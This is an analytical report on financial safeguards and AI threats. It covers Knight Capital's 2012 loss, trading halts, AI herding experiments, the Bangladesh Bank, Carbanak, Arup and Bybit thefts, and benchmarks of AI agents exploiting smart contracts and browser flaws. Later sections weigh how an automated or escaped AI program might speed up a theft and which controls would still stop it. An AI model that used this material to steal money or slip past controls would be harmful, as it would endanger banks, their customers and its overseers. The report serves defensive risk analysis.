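Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million, according to SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). (News reports at the time usually said $440 million.)

Knight had written new code for the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed shares, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was finished.

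When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent out orders for them without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost about 7% of the value of those positions. Knight's staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

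Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. But the limit was only there for people to monitor, and exceeding it did not stop any orders.

### What the safeguards can stop

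US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash and revised them after 2010. The revised rules stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and until the next morning at 20%. A halt gives investors time to find cash and check the news, which would have been useful in 1987. But the prospect of a halt can also frighten people into selling before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced halts for falls of 5% and 7%. Falling prices triggered both on two of the first four trading days, and China abandoned the halts.

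Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands to limit moves in single stocks. The bands block trades too far from a share's average price over the past five minutes, and the limit is usually 5% for large companies. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This prevents trades like Accenture's at one cent, but a price can still fall a long way in steps. The bands can also hinder arbitrage. On 24 August 2015 they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many in exchange-traded funds, which made it harder for traders to bring the funds' prices back into line with the shares the funds held.

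Pre-trade risk limits stop orders before they reach the exchange. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to block orders that look like mistakes or would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset amount. The SEC penalised Knight for breaking this rule. If the limits fail, a kill switch can block new orders and cancel waiting ones. The firm still holds whatever it has already bought, and unless the switch is automatic, someone has to realise quickly enough that it is needed.

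Exchanges can also cancel erroneous trades. After the flash crash they cancelled trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, in 286 securities, according to SEC testimony to Congress. They chose that threshold afterwards, so traders buying during the crash couldn't have known that they would keep shares bought at a 59% discount but lose those bought at 61%. Exchanges have since set the thresholds in advance, because traders are reluctant to buy in a crash if they may lose the purchase and still be bound by the sale they made to offset it. Under these rules, the exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%.

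Trade surveillance usually works only after the event. In 2012 the SEC required exchanges to build a joint record of every order in US shares and options, including the account behind each order.

These safeguards would seriously hinder a machine trying to take a large sum quickly. Its broker should refuse orders that are too large for its account. If it pushed a share's price far enough to make a fortune, trading in that share would pause, and the exchange might cancel the machine's most profitable trades. US share trades also take one business day to settle, so the broker has time to freeze the account before the money leaves.

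Causing a crash would not in itself make money. The $460 million Knight lost went to the many traders on the other side of its orders. To profit from a crash, a machine would need to hold the right positions beforehand. The safeguards are much weaker against a trader who makes modest profits over months through ordinary orders. They also depend on firms setting them up properly, and many cryptocurrency exchanges have few of them.

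### Would AI traders make crowding worse?

Central banks and other authorities worry that AI could make events like August 2007 more common. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 about many firms relying on the same few models, and the Bank of England raised a similar concern in 2025. If most funds use one model to interpret an announcement and it gets the meaning wrong, they will make the same mistake at the same time. The International Monetary Fund has also named herding, in which investors ignore their own information and follow the crowd, among the main risks.

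Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, tested herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, which they presented at the Bank of Finland in June. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with language models. The players trade an asset worth either 0 or 100, at a price that starts at 50. Each player sees what earlier players did and gets a private signal, white for good news and blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Before seeing their signal, players say what they would do for each colour, which shows whether the signal affects their decision. One player then trades, and a market maker adjusts the price.

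In one version, the market maker knows there is news about the asset. The price then reflects everything earlier trades reveal, so players do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the market maker thinks there is probably no news and raises the price too slowly after purchases, so following the crowd can be profitable.

| Share of decisions | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
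|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Followed the crowd | about 5% | 0% | about 6% | 0% |

The bottom row is a subset of the row above it, and its figures for people are estimates. The AI figures are averages over four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. None of the models followed the crowd, and people rarely did, so the difference in herding itself is only about five percentage points.

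The models avoided herding largely because they ignored useful information. In one round with uncertain news, there had been four purchases and one sale, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 used only its signal to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case.

A firm trying to make money would want to correct that error. When Hansen and Lee told the models whenever following the crowd was the best choice, the models followed it in 47% of decisions with uncertain news, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. In simulations of longer markets, agents instructed this way usually brought the price to the correct value faster, but occasionally a few wrong signals led them all to the wrong price.

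The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When red meant good news and green meant bad, a quarter of decisions were the opposite of what the signals implied. Claude 3.5 made all of those errors, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected.

All four models are now old, and the experiment was small. It also left out the borrowing and the lenders' demands for repayment that turned losses into forced sales in 2007. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress.

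More fundamentally, the study doesn't test the central banks' main concern. The computer gave each agent its own signal, with its own chance of being wrong. In a real market, agents running the same model would read the same news and could all misread it in the same way. Even if each agent followed its own judgement, they could then all sell at once, as the insured funds did in 1987. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that using AI to interpret news could make traders' signals more alike. They also cite research in which language models shared a preference for large companies' shares. The memecoin vaults that bought one token within the same hour all ran the same model.

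Using a mixture of models might help, but that is uncertain too. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed language models in a simulated market with six traders and 50 rounds, and behavior varied widely between models. The paper suggests that earlier experiments may have looked calm because they included too few kinds of agent, and that prices do not necessarily become steadier as agents adapt to one another. A more direct test of crowding would give many agents the same real news, let them borrow, and measure how closely their trades matched as losses grew.

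## How has money been stolen from banks and payment systems, and what limits such thefts?

Theft needs no starting capital or skill at forecasting, so for a capable program, it might be a faster way to get rich than trading. But in the best-documented bank thefts, the thieves had to break into a computer, get a second bank to pay out, and then turn the payment into something that nobody could take back.

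### How banks pay each other

Suppose a clothing maker in Dhaka owes $10,000 to a supplier in Manila and instructs her bank to pay. Her bank cannot write in the Manila bank's books, but both banks keep dollar accounts at the same bank in New York, their correspondent bank. The Dhaka bank sends New York a message asking it to move $10,000 from one account to the other. Most such messages travel over SWIFT, a network owned by its member banks. Four balances then change:

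| Whose ledger | Whose account | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Dhaka bank | Clothing maker | −$10,000 |
| New York bank | Dhaka bank | −$10,000 |
| New York bank | Manila bank | +$10,000 |
| Manila bank | Supplier | +$10,000 |

The banks only update their balances with each other, so no money moves, as Trade Finance Global points out. The change in New York is the settlement, the transfer that completes the payment between the two banks. If the two banks had no correspondent in common, the payment would have to pass through a chain of banks, according to CPMI, a committee of central banks that studies payment systems. After settlement, each bank compares its own record of its New York account with the statement from New York, a step called reconciliation.

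Suppose a thief breaks into the Dhaka bank's computers and changes his own balance from $100 to $1 million. No other bank's ledger has changed. He has a false claim on one bank, and he can spend it only if that bank hands over cash or sends a payment from its real balance in New York. If the Dhaka bank has $200,000 there and no right to overdraw, the bank in New York will not pay out $1 million. The Dhaka bank's books also no longer balance, because they show it owing customers $999,900 that it never received, and a routine check should reveal the gap.

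A forged payment order is more useful to a thief than a false balance, because a correspondent bank that accepts the order as genuine will send real money.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forged payment orders in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, which kept a dollar account there. US prosecutors blame a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government. In 2018 they charged one alleged member and accused the team of trying to steal at least $1 billion from banks between 2015 and 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

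The thieves prepared for more than a year. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement, they began researching banks in Bangladesh in October 2014. In January 2015 employees of the central bank received emails from an invented job applicant, with a link to a harmful file that at least three of the bank's computers tried to download. In May someone opened four US dollar accounts in Manila under false names. The thieves reached the system that handled the bank's SWIFT messages only in late January 2016, days before the theft. Orders sent from the bank's own computers passed as authentic, so the thieves did not have to break into SWIFT's network.

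Krishna Das and Jonathan Spicer reported for the news agency Reuters that 35 orders, totaling $951 million, reached the New York Fed on Thursday 4 February. The Fed rejected all of them because they did not name the correspondent banks. The thieves corrected the mistake and sent the orders again, and this time the Fed paid five, worth $101 million.

The orders were very unusual. Bangladesh Bank had sent only 285 in the previous eight months, none of which paid an individual, but most of the new ones did. Credit card companies can spot such patterns as they happen, but the New York Fed usually looked for them a day later. Its staff mainly checked for formatting errors, US sanctions and money laundering. Reuters (2016) reported that Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, said the staff had "acted properly" because the thieves had valid credentials. Those credentials got the orders through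 one check, which is a good reason to have another. Holding every payment to an individual until someone had phoned the client would have stopped the four payments that became the $81 million loss.

The fifth payment, $20 million to a foundation in Sri Lanka, failed because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, and a Sri Lankan bank both asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the money was returned, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*.

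Luck also helped save the $850 million in the other 30 orders. The thieves wanted to send hundreds of millions more to the Manila bank, whose branch was in Jupiter Street. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran, so the Fed's staff looked at the orders more closely. The four payments already sent to Manila contained the same word, but the staff noticed it too late. Months later, US congresswoman Carolyn Maloney was still asking why the Fed had paid five orders and not the others.

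The thieves appear to have chosen the date for its weekends and holidays. The Fed first queried 12 of the orders when it was nearly 4 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka, the start of the weekend there. Malware had disabled the printer that printed incoming messages, and the official on duty took this for an ordinary fault. Bank staff discovered the theft on Saturday afternoon. They tried to reach the Fed by email, then by telephone and fax, but the Fed monitored the address and numbers they used only on weekdays. It was Monday evening in New York before the Fed told the bank in Dhaka that it had alerted the other banks.

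### From Jupiter Street to the casinos

Meanwhile, the $81 million was at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC). On Friday afternoon someone withdrew $22.7 million in cash from one of the four accounts and deposited it in an account opened minutes earlier at the same branch. Headquarters staff found this odd, and the bank put a hold on the accounts at 6.27 p.m. It lifted the hold about an hour later, after the branch manager, Maia Deguito, vouched for the transactions, as Das, Quadir and Lema reported in *Bangladesh officials visit Manila to seek recovery of bank heist money* (2016).

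Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. On Tuesday RCBC had Bangladesh Bank's warnings by 9.15 a.m., according to its own documents, but its settlements department did not start emailing the branch until 10.59. The branch paid out $58.15 million between 10.24 and 11.35, and by evening the four accounts held $68,305. The former senator who led the Philippine inquiry said that only $15.2 million had gone before 11.19, so about $43 million left in the last 16 minutes. RCBC instead told the Senate that the warnings were badly formatted, had not been marked urgent and went unread until evening.

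The thieves then had to launder the money, or hide where it came from. Most of it passed through accounts in the name of a businessman, William Go, who says his signature was forged. It then went to a money transfer company, Philrem, whose president told the Philippine Senate that $30 million went to a casino junket operator, an agent who brings in wealthy gamblers. Inquirer's *Dirty money secrets in PH exposed* quotes an official of the country's anti-money-laundering council as saying that the trail ended at the casinos. Chips bought with stolen money can pass between players and be cashed in as apparent winnings, and Philippine law did not require casinos to report suspicious customers until it was changed in 2017.

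A court convicted Deguito of money laundering in 2019, and the Philippine central bank fined RCBC the equivalent of about $20 million, according to CPO Magazine. RCBC blames someone inside Bangladesh Bank. Investigators in Bangladesh have also suspected inside help, though the bank's defences were so poor that outsiders may not have needed it. A police forensic expert told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and connected its SWIFT computers through second-hand $10 switches. The thieves got in through software, but the most expensive failures were in people and procedures at three banks.

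More than ten years later, the police in Dhaka have still not filed their report with the court. They missed the deadline for the hundredth time in November 2026, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026).

### Carbanak and the cash machines

Another gang, called Carbanak after its malware, did change balances. It attacked more than 100 financial institutions in 40 countries from 2013 and took about €1 billion, according to the European Banking Federation's *EBF helps global police probe into ‘Carbanak’ bank robberies* (2018). The gang got in by sending the malware to bank employees, then used the banks' software to control ledgers and cash machines.

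In an example the security company Kaspersky gave in 2015, the gang would raise a customer's balance from $1,000 to $10,000 and transfer $9,000 to itself. The customer still had $1,000 and noticed nothing, and the bank bore the loss. The false entry disguised a payment out of the bank's own money rather than creating new money, and the gang still needed an account to receive it.

The gang also ordered cash machines to pay out while accomplices waited beside them. This didn't require an account, but someone had to go to each machine, and each machine held a limited number of notes. Kaspersky estimated that a typical robbery took two to four months from the first infected computer and brought in up to $10 million. The gang converted its profits to cryptocurrency, used that to load prepaid cards, then bought cars and houses, according to OCCRP's *Billion-dollar Cybercrime Syndicate Leader Arrested*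 (2018). Spanish police arrested the suspected leader in Alicante in 2018.

### Arup's video call

Thieves robbed Arup, the British engineering firm, by deceiving an employee rather than breaking into its computers. In January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call on which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an imitation that the thieves had made with AI from public recordings, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

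The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. He discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters.

The deepfakes were less impressive than the result suggests. According to the AI Incident Database, the deepfaked callers asked the employee to introduce himself but did not otherwise converse with him, and mostly gave orders before the call ended abruptly. The theft relied on deceiving him and on a procedure that let him send so much money without a second check, such as a call to a number the firm already had on file.

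### Bybit's $1.5 billion

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI (2025) blamed North Korea. Bybit required several people to approve a large transfer, but the thieves had tampered with an outside supplier's software that the approvers used. The approvers saw a routine transfer while authorising a different one. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* covers the technical evidence. The software was the main weak point, but the procedure also failed, because several approvers who rely on the same software provide little more protection than one.

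Within five days of the Bybit theft, the thieves had exchanged some of the money for Bitcoin and other assets and spread it over thousands of addresses. They did not need a bank account under a false name or have to wait for a branch to open. Bybit borrowed from other exchanges to cover the shortfall and stayed in business.

### How much came back

| Theft | Amount taken | Publicly known recovery |
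|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | $81 million, not counting the $20 million that Sri Lanka returned | About $15 million |
| Carbanak | About €1 billion | No public total |
| Arup | About $25.6 million | No public figure |
| Bybit | About $1.5 billion | About 4% frozen by April 2025 |

Sources differ slightly on how much of the stolen Bangladesh money was returned or frozen. Business Insurance gives about $15 million returned and another $2.7 million frozen, while Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* gives about $14 million, plus the $68,000 left at RCBC. By Business Insurance's count, the thieves and their helpers kept about 7% of the $951 million they had tried to transfer. A court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025, but it cannot simply take money from a bank in Manila, and Bangladesh Bank was still suing RCBC in New York in 2026.

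The Bybit figure comes from the exchange's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who also said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money and had lost track of about 28%. Money that can be traced may still not be recovered.

Bank transfers can be reversed only in some cases. Once the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has settled a payment, Bangladesh Bank cannot undo it. It can send a recall, a request to return the money, and the receiving bank can agree if the money is still in the account. The receiving bank may also be able to freeze the account, but the law may restrict this. In the Philippines, nobody could freeze the stolen funds until someone had filed a criminal case.

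A blockchain has no receiving bank that a victim can ask to return the money. A transfer is practically final within minutes, and normally only whoever holds the key to the receiving address can send the money back. But companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, and exchanges can freeze whatever arrives in their customers' accounts. In 2016 most Ethereum users agreed to rewrite that blockchain's ledger to undo a large theft, but they did not do so when money Bybit held on Ethereum was later stolen.

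Stolen money is easier to trace on a blockchain because anyone can read the ledger. Investigators could follow much of the money stolen from Bybit for months, but they could not stop it. Banks in Manila had four days in which they could have stopped the stolen money there, but investigators could not trace it after it reached the casinos.

### Controls that still work after a break-in

Bank identity checks make it harder for a thief to receive money. RCBC's checks failed completely, since all four account holders were fictitious. But the thieves needed the accounts ready long before the theft, and opening them exposed the people who helped. Identity checks are weaker against accounts that real people have sold or lent, because the documents are genuine.

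To detect money laundering, banks look for activity that does not fit the customer. Four accounts that had been dormant since May and then received $81 million should have been easy to spot, and RCBC's headquarters did notice. The hold failed because the bank accepted the word of the manager whose branch was under suspicion.

Sanctions lists are a cruder tool because they only stop payments to named people, ships and companies. A payment to a thief using a new false name will normally go through. The lists worked in New York only because a street name happened to match a listed name, and a bank that relied on such matches would miss nearly all thieves.

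A delay gives the other controls time to work. If RCBC had made customers wait one more working day to withdraw unusually large sums, the $58 million that left on Tuesday morning would still have been there when staff read the warnings. But delays annoy honest customers, who may need to complete a house purchase that afternoon, so banks have good reason to delay only unusual payments.

Since 2016 banks have tried to fix some of these faults. The New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for the roughly 250 central banks and other institutions that hold accounts with it. CPMI's *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (2018) sets out a joint strategy for the wider system, because weak security at one institution can put others at risk. Even a correspondent bank with good security may still receive a convincing fraudulent order from a bank that has been hacked.

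### What an automated thief could do faster

Software could shorten much of the preparation for a theft. A language model can study a bank's staff and write a believable job application in fluent Bengali, and AI systems can increasingly find software flaws. A language model would be unlikely to misspell "foundation" as "fundation", or to leave the correspondent banks out of 35 payment orders. It could also run a video call in which fake colleagues answer questions. Several of the mistakes that limited past thefts would therefore disappear, so banks should not count on them.

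Speed helps much less once the money is in a bank. The thieves needed accounts in Manila, at least one dishonest or careless person at the branch, and someone to collect the cash. They also had to wait from Friday until Tuesday for the branch to reopen. A program could recruit people for these jobs by message, but any of them could steal the money, talk to the police or get caught. Sending more orders faster would also make the pattern easier to spot.

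Cryptocurrency removes most of these steps, which makes Bybit a more worrying example for automated theft than Bangladesh Bank. A program can hold the keys, split the money among thousands of addresses in minutes and spend some of it directly, for example on rented computers. It would still need buyers to convert a billion dollars' worth into ordinary money, and large buyers usually have bank accounts and legal duties. North Korea's government also protects its thieves and does not extradite them, whereas a program that had escaped from its developers would start without that protection.

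A court can generally order someone who received stolen money as a gift to return it, even if they did not know where it came from, and anyone who did know may go to prison. Kim Wong, a junket operator in Manila, denied any part in the Bangladesh Bank theft but told the Philippine Senate that he would return $4.63 million, according to Fortune (2016). He later handed over more, and his payments make up nearly all the money Bangladesh has recovered from the Philippines.

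## How well can AI agents attack financial software, and are banks ready?

The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank prepared for more than a year. An AI agent that could find and exploit software flaws by itself might shorten that work to days or hours. Researchers have tested this ability most closely on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move assets automatically. Their code is usually public and no employee approves withdrawals, so a mistake in it can let a stranger take the money. In November 2025, a thief exploited a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application.

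### 405 contracts robbed again in simulation

In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money, in dollars, AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They ran each test on a private copy of the blockchain as it stood before the theft, so the agent couldn't affect the real one. The agent received the contract's code and balances, and had an hour to write and test a program that would take the money.

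Ten models had eight attempts at each of 405 contracts, and at least one model succeeded on 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulation. The models may have read published descriptions of many of the real thefts from these contracts during training, so the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts in this group, worth up to $4.6 million.

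Two contracts supplied 92% of that sum, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. On the most valuable one, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked every pool of money with the same flaw. Otherwise, the amount taken depended mostly on how much a contract held and hardly at all on how complicated its code was. Xiao and colleagues also report that the total the models took doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. That rate is an unreliable basis for a forecast, since a model can double its total by exploiting one more high-value contract.

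Each agent in the simulation had the advantage of starting with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. A real thief without capital would have to borrow, though some smart contracts make very large loans to anyone who repays within the same transaction.

### A profit of $109 per flaw

A thief does not know in advance which contracts have flaws, and checking the sound ones costs money too. To include that cost, the researchers pointed their agents at contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one large blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, in the six months to October 2025. They kept only tokens with recent trades, published code and at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849. GPT-5 found two zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them):

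| | |
|---|---|
| Simulated takings from the two flaws | $3,694 |
| Cost of checking 2,849 contracts, at $1.22 each | $3,476 |
| Profit | $218 |
| Profit per flaw | $109 |

A margin this thin is very sensitive to the price of running a model. If the cost per contract fell by half, the profit would rise from $218 to $1,956. Such a fall is quite likely, because Claude models needed about two thirds less text to produce a successful attack at the end of 2025 than six months earlier.

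However, cheaper models would not increase the amount taken. The agent had already checked every token that passed the filters, and the tokens with published code that it skipped had less than $1,000 to take. So half a year of new tokens on a busy blockchain yielded less than $4,000. The researchers did not scan older contracts, which can hold far more.

Other people were also looking for flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by one of them and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent discovered the other flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. An automated thief would face competition, as a trader with a good forecast does, because only one competitor can take the money.

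### EVMbench and its critics

In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can detect, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Most of the flaws come from competitions that pay programmers to find them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the original results on 120 flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% and fixed 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 detected the most, at 45.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%.

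OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts and publishes widely used code for them, found two problems with the benchmark. Most of the competition reports were public before the models' training data ended, so a model might recognise a flaw it had read about. And at least four of the flaws classed as serious could not be exploited. One attack needed a subtraction with a negative result to wrap round to an enormous positive number, which the contract's version of its programming language does not allow.

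The four mistakes matter less than the contamination, because removing four flaws out of 120 would change a detection score by only a few percentage points. The mistakes are also unlikely to explain a high exploit score, because an agent gets that score by draining a contract on a test blockchain.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) dealt with the contamination by collecting 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade. Five agents then tried to carry out the thefts on copies of the blockchain, with six hours for each case, and all 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions, and others could not put together the necessary series of loans, permissions and trades.

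EVMbench had concluded that finding a flaw is hard and using it is comparatively easy, but on these 22 thefts, using the flaw was the harder part.

### Why the scores disagree

Other tests on real thefts have given much higher scores. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 thefts and used 200 of them to test exploitation. An agent's score is the share of the real thief's profit that it took, up to 100%. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7% and took $57.4 million in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per case. Memory of the thefts does not explain most of this performance, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on thefts from before 2025 and 38.8% on later ones, which happened after its training data ended.

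In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported since the start of the year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, exploited all 12 contracts. It took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model. One of the contracts belonged to Truebit, which lost $26 million in the real theft, so that one case probably accounts for most of this total too.

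Much of the disagreement comes from how much help the agents had:

| Test | Cases | Help given to the agent | Best exploit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | Flaws from audits | Simplified test blockchain | 71.0% |
| Re-Evaluating EVMBench | 22 thefts from 2026 | No hints | 0% |
| CyberChainBench | 200 thefts | Type and location of the flaw | 43.7% of the thief's profit |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 update | 12 thefts from 2026 | Eight attempts and ample starting money | 12 out of 12 |

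Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.4% in CyberChainBench, where it was told which part of the code was faulty, but failed on all 22 cases in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, where it had to do everything itself. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but hints also raised one agent's exploit score in EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%. A skilled thief could supply such hints, so the scores with help are a fair guide to what a person and an agent could do together. The failure on all 22 cases is a better guide to what the models of February 2026 could do alone.

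Copying also inflates scores, because anyone can read a past attack on the blockchain and try it again. In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered contracts so that the published attack failed but the flaw remained, for instance by requiring users to register before withdrawing. Agents given the public answers had a success rate 10.9 percentage points lower on the altered contracts than on the originals.

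Mythos Preview's score of 12 out of 12 is stronger evidence, since the thefts were new to it. None of these tests included the strongest public models of late 2026, which are probably better than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 at this work.

### Did AI find the flaws behind the thefts of 2026?

Thieves stole almost $600 million from two cryptocurrency businesses in April 2026. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that investigators widely blame groups linked to North Korea. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, thought it highly likely that the thieves had used AI, because the attacks were much more sophisticated than earlier ones. There is no evidence that the thieves had access to Mythos.

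The researchers Bloomberg interviewed also pointed to a near doubling in one month of attacks on decentralised finance (lending and trading through smart contracts). Most of those attacks were small, as one would expect from cheap automated searches. But the increase could have other causes, and blockchain records don't show how a thief planned an attack.

The Truebit theft was similar. It exploited a flaw in code more than five years old. Few people would have bothered to reread that code, but an agent could check it for a dollar or two. A security specialist told DL News that the theft was a likely candidate for AI help, though nobody has confirmed that AI was used.

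The closest thing to direct evidence comes from *The End of Long Embargoes*, published in the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust. In July 2026, sixteen volunteers used AI models to search 390 Bitcoin-related software projects in just over a day. They found 4,962 possible flaws, 85 of which the models rated critical. One of the flaws was in BTCPay Server, a program merchants use to accept Bitcoin. The volunteers reported it privately, and within days thieves were using it to take merchants' money.

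This shows that AI could find a flaw that thieves then used, but the thieves may have found it without AI, by reading the code themselves or hearing about the report. The developers of Bitcoin's main software still took the risk seriously. They used to keep serious flaws secret for up to a year, but in October they stopped doing so for any flaw that an AI model could easily find.

Several cases are suspected, but none has been proven. Given how well the models do in simulation, at least one of the suspicions is probably right.

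### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks use the same operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws before others discovered them.

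After finding a flaw in software, an attacker must still work out how to use it to take control of a computer. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, measures how far AI models get in doing this. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained full control of that part in 21 cases, and no other model with the same tools did so in any. Anthropic ran the tests of its Claude models itself, but the researchers checked the results.

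In a second test, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview turned 157 of 898 known flaws into working attacks within two hours, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had switched off some of the usual protections, so the scores are a better measure of the gap between the models than of the danger to a well-run bank.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No staff were defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

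Some experts at first thought Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some of them were describing an earlier version of the model. Others relied on older tests, where the best models looked much alike because they all scored close to the maximum. On newer, harder tests, Epoch AI found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws.

### Why a bank is harder to rob than a smart contract

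An agent that attacks a smart contract can practise on an exact copy until the attack works, then carry it out in one transaction. An attacker cannot download a copy of a bank's systems, so it has to learn how they fit together by probing them, and each probe may alert the bank's staff.

Most of a bank's own code is also secret, which slows an attacker but is not a complete defence. In CyberChainBench, about a fifth of the contracts had no published source code, and the agents had to work from a partial reconstruction. Xiao and colleagues expect models to get better at analysing secret programs. Banks also buy much of their software from companies that sell it to anyone, and use free components whose code is public.

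The more important difference is that a bank has several layers of control. After breaking into one computer, a thief may still need a second employee's approval, a payment below the limit, an account to receive it and a bank that does not question the transfer. Suppose he must pass five independent controls and has a 50% chance at each. He would succeed in about 3% of attempts. With an 80% chance at each, he would succeed in about 33%. Layers therefore protect a bank very well against a mediocre attacker, but that protection shrinks quickly if AI improves the attacker's chances at every layer. It shrinks further if the layers share a weakness, as they did at Bybit, where all the approvers relied on the same software.

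Some layers of defence have nothing to do with software. An AI model can't shorten the delay caused by a public holiday in Manila, and a bank can still freeze an account after a perfect intrusion.

Banks can also repair their systems. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, only 153 were designed to let their owners replace faulty code. The others could not be changed once they were on the blockchain, so their owners could at best warn customers to withdraw their money. The benefit to a bank depends on how quickly it makes repairs.

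### Old systems, shared suppliers and slow patching

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Banks usually test patches before installing them, because a faulty one can stop payments or close cash machines. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, says in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that testing first works less well when AI finds flaws faster. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the ESRB says AI models can now do it in minutes or hours.

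Suppose a bank can test and install 20 urgent patches a month and normally receives 15. If the number doubles to 30, the bank will have a backlog of 60 patches after six months. It can leave those flaws open to attack, or it can test each patch less and risk breaking something. Testing less is not obviously safer, since a careless software update caused Knight Capital's $460 million loss in 2012.

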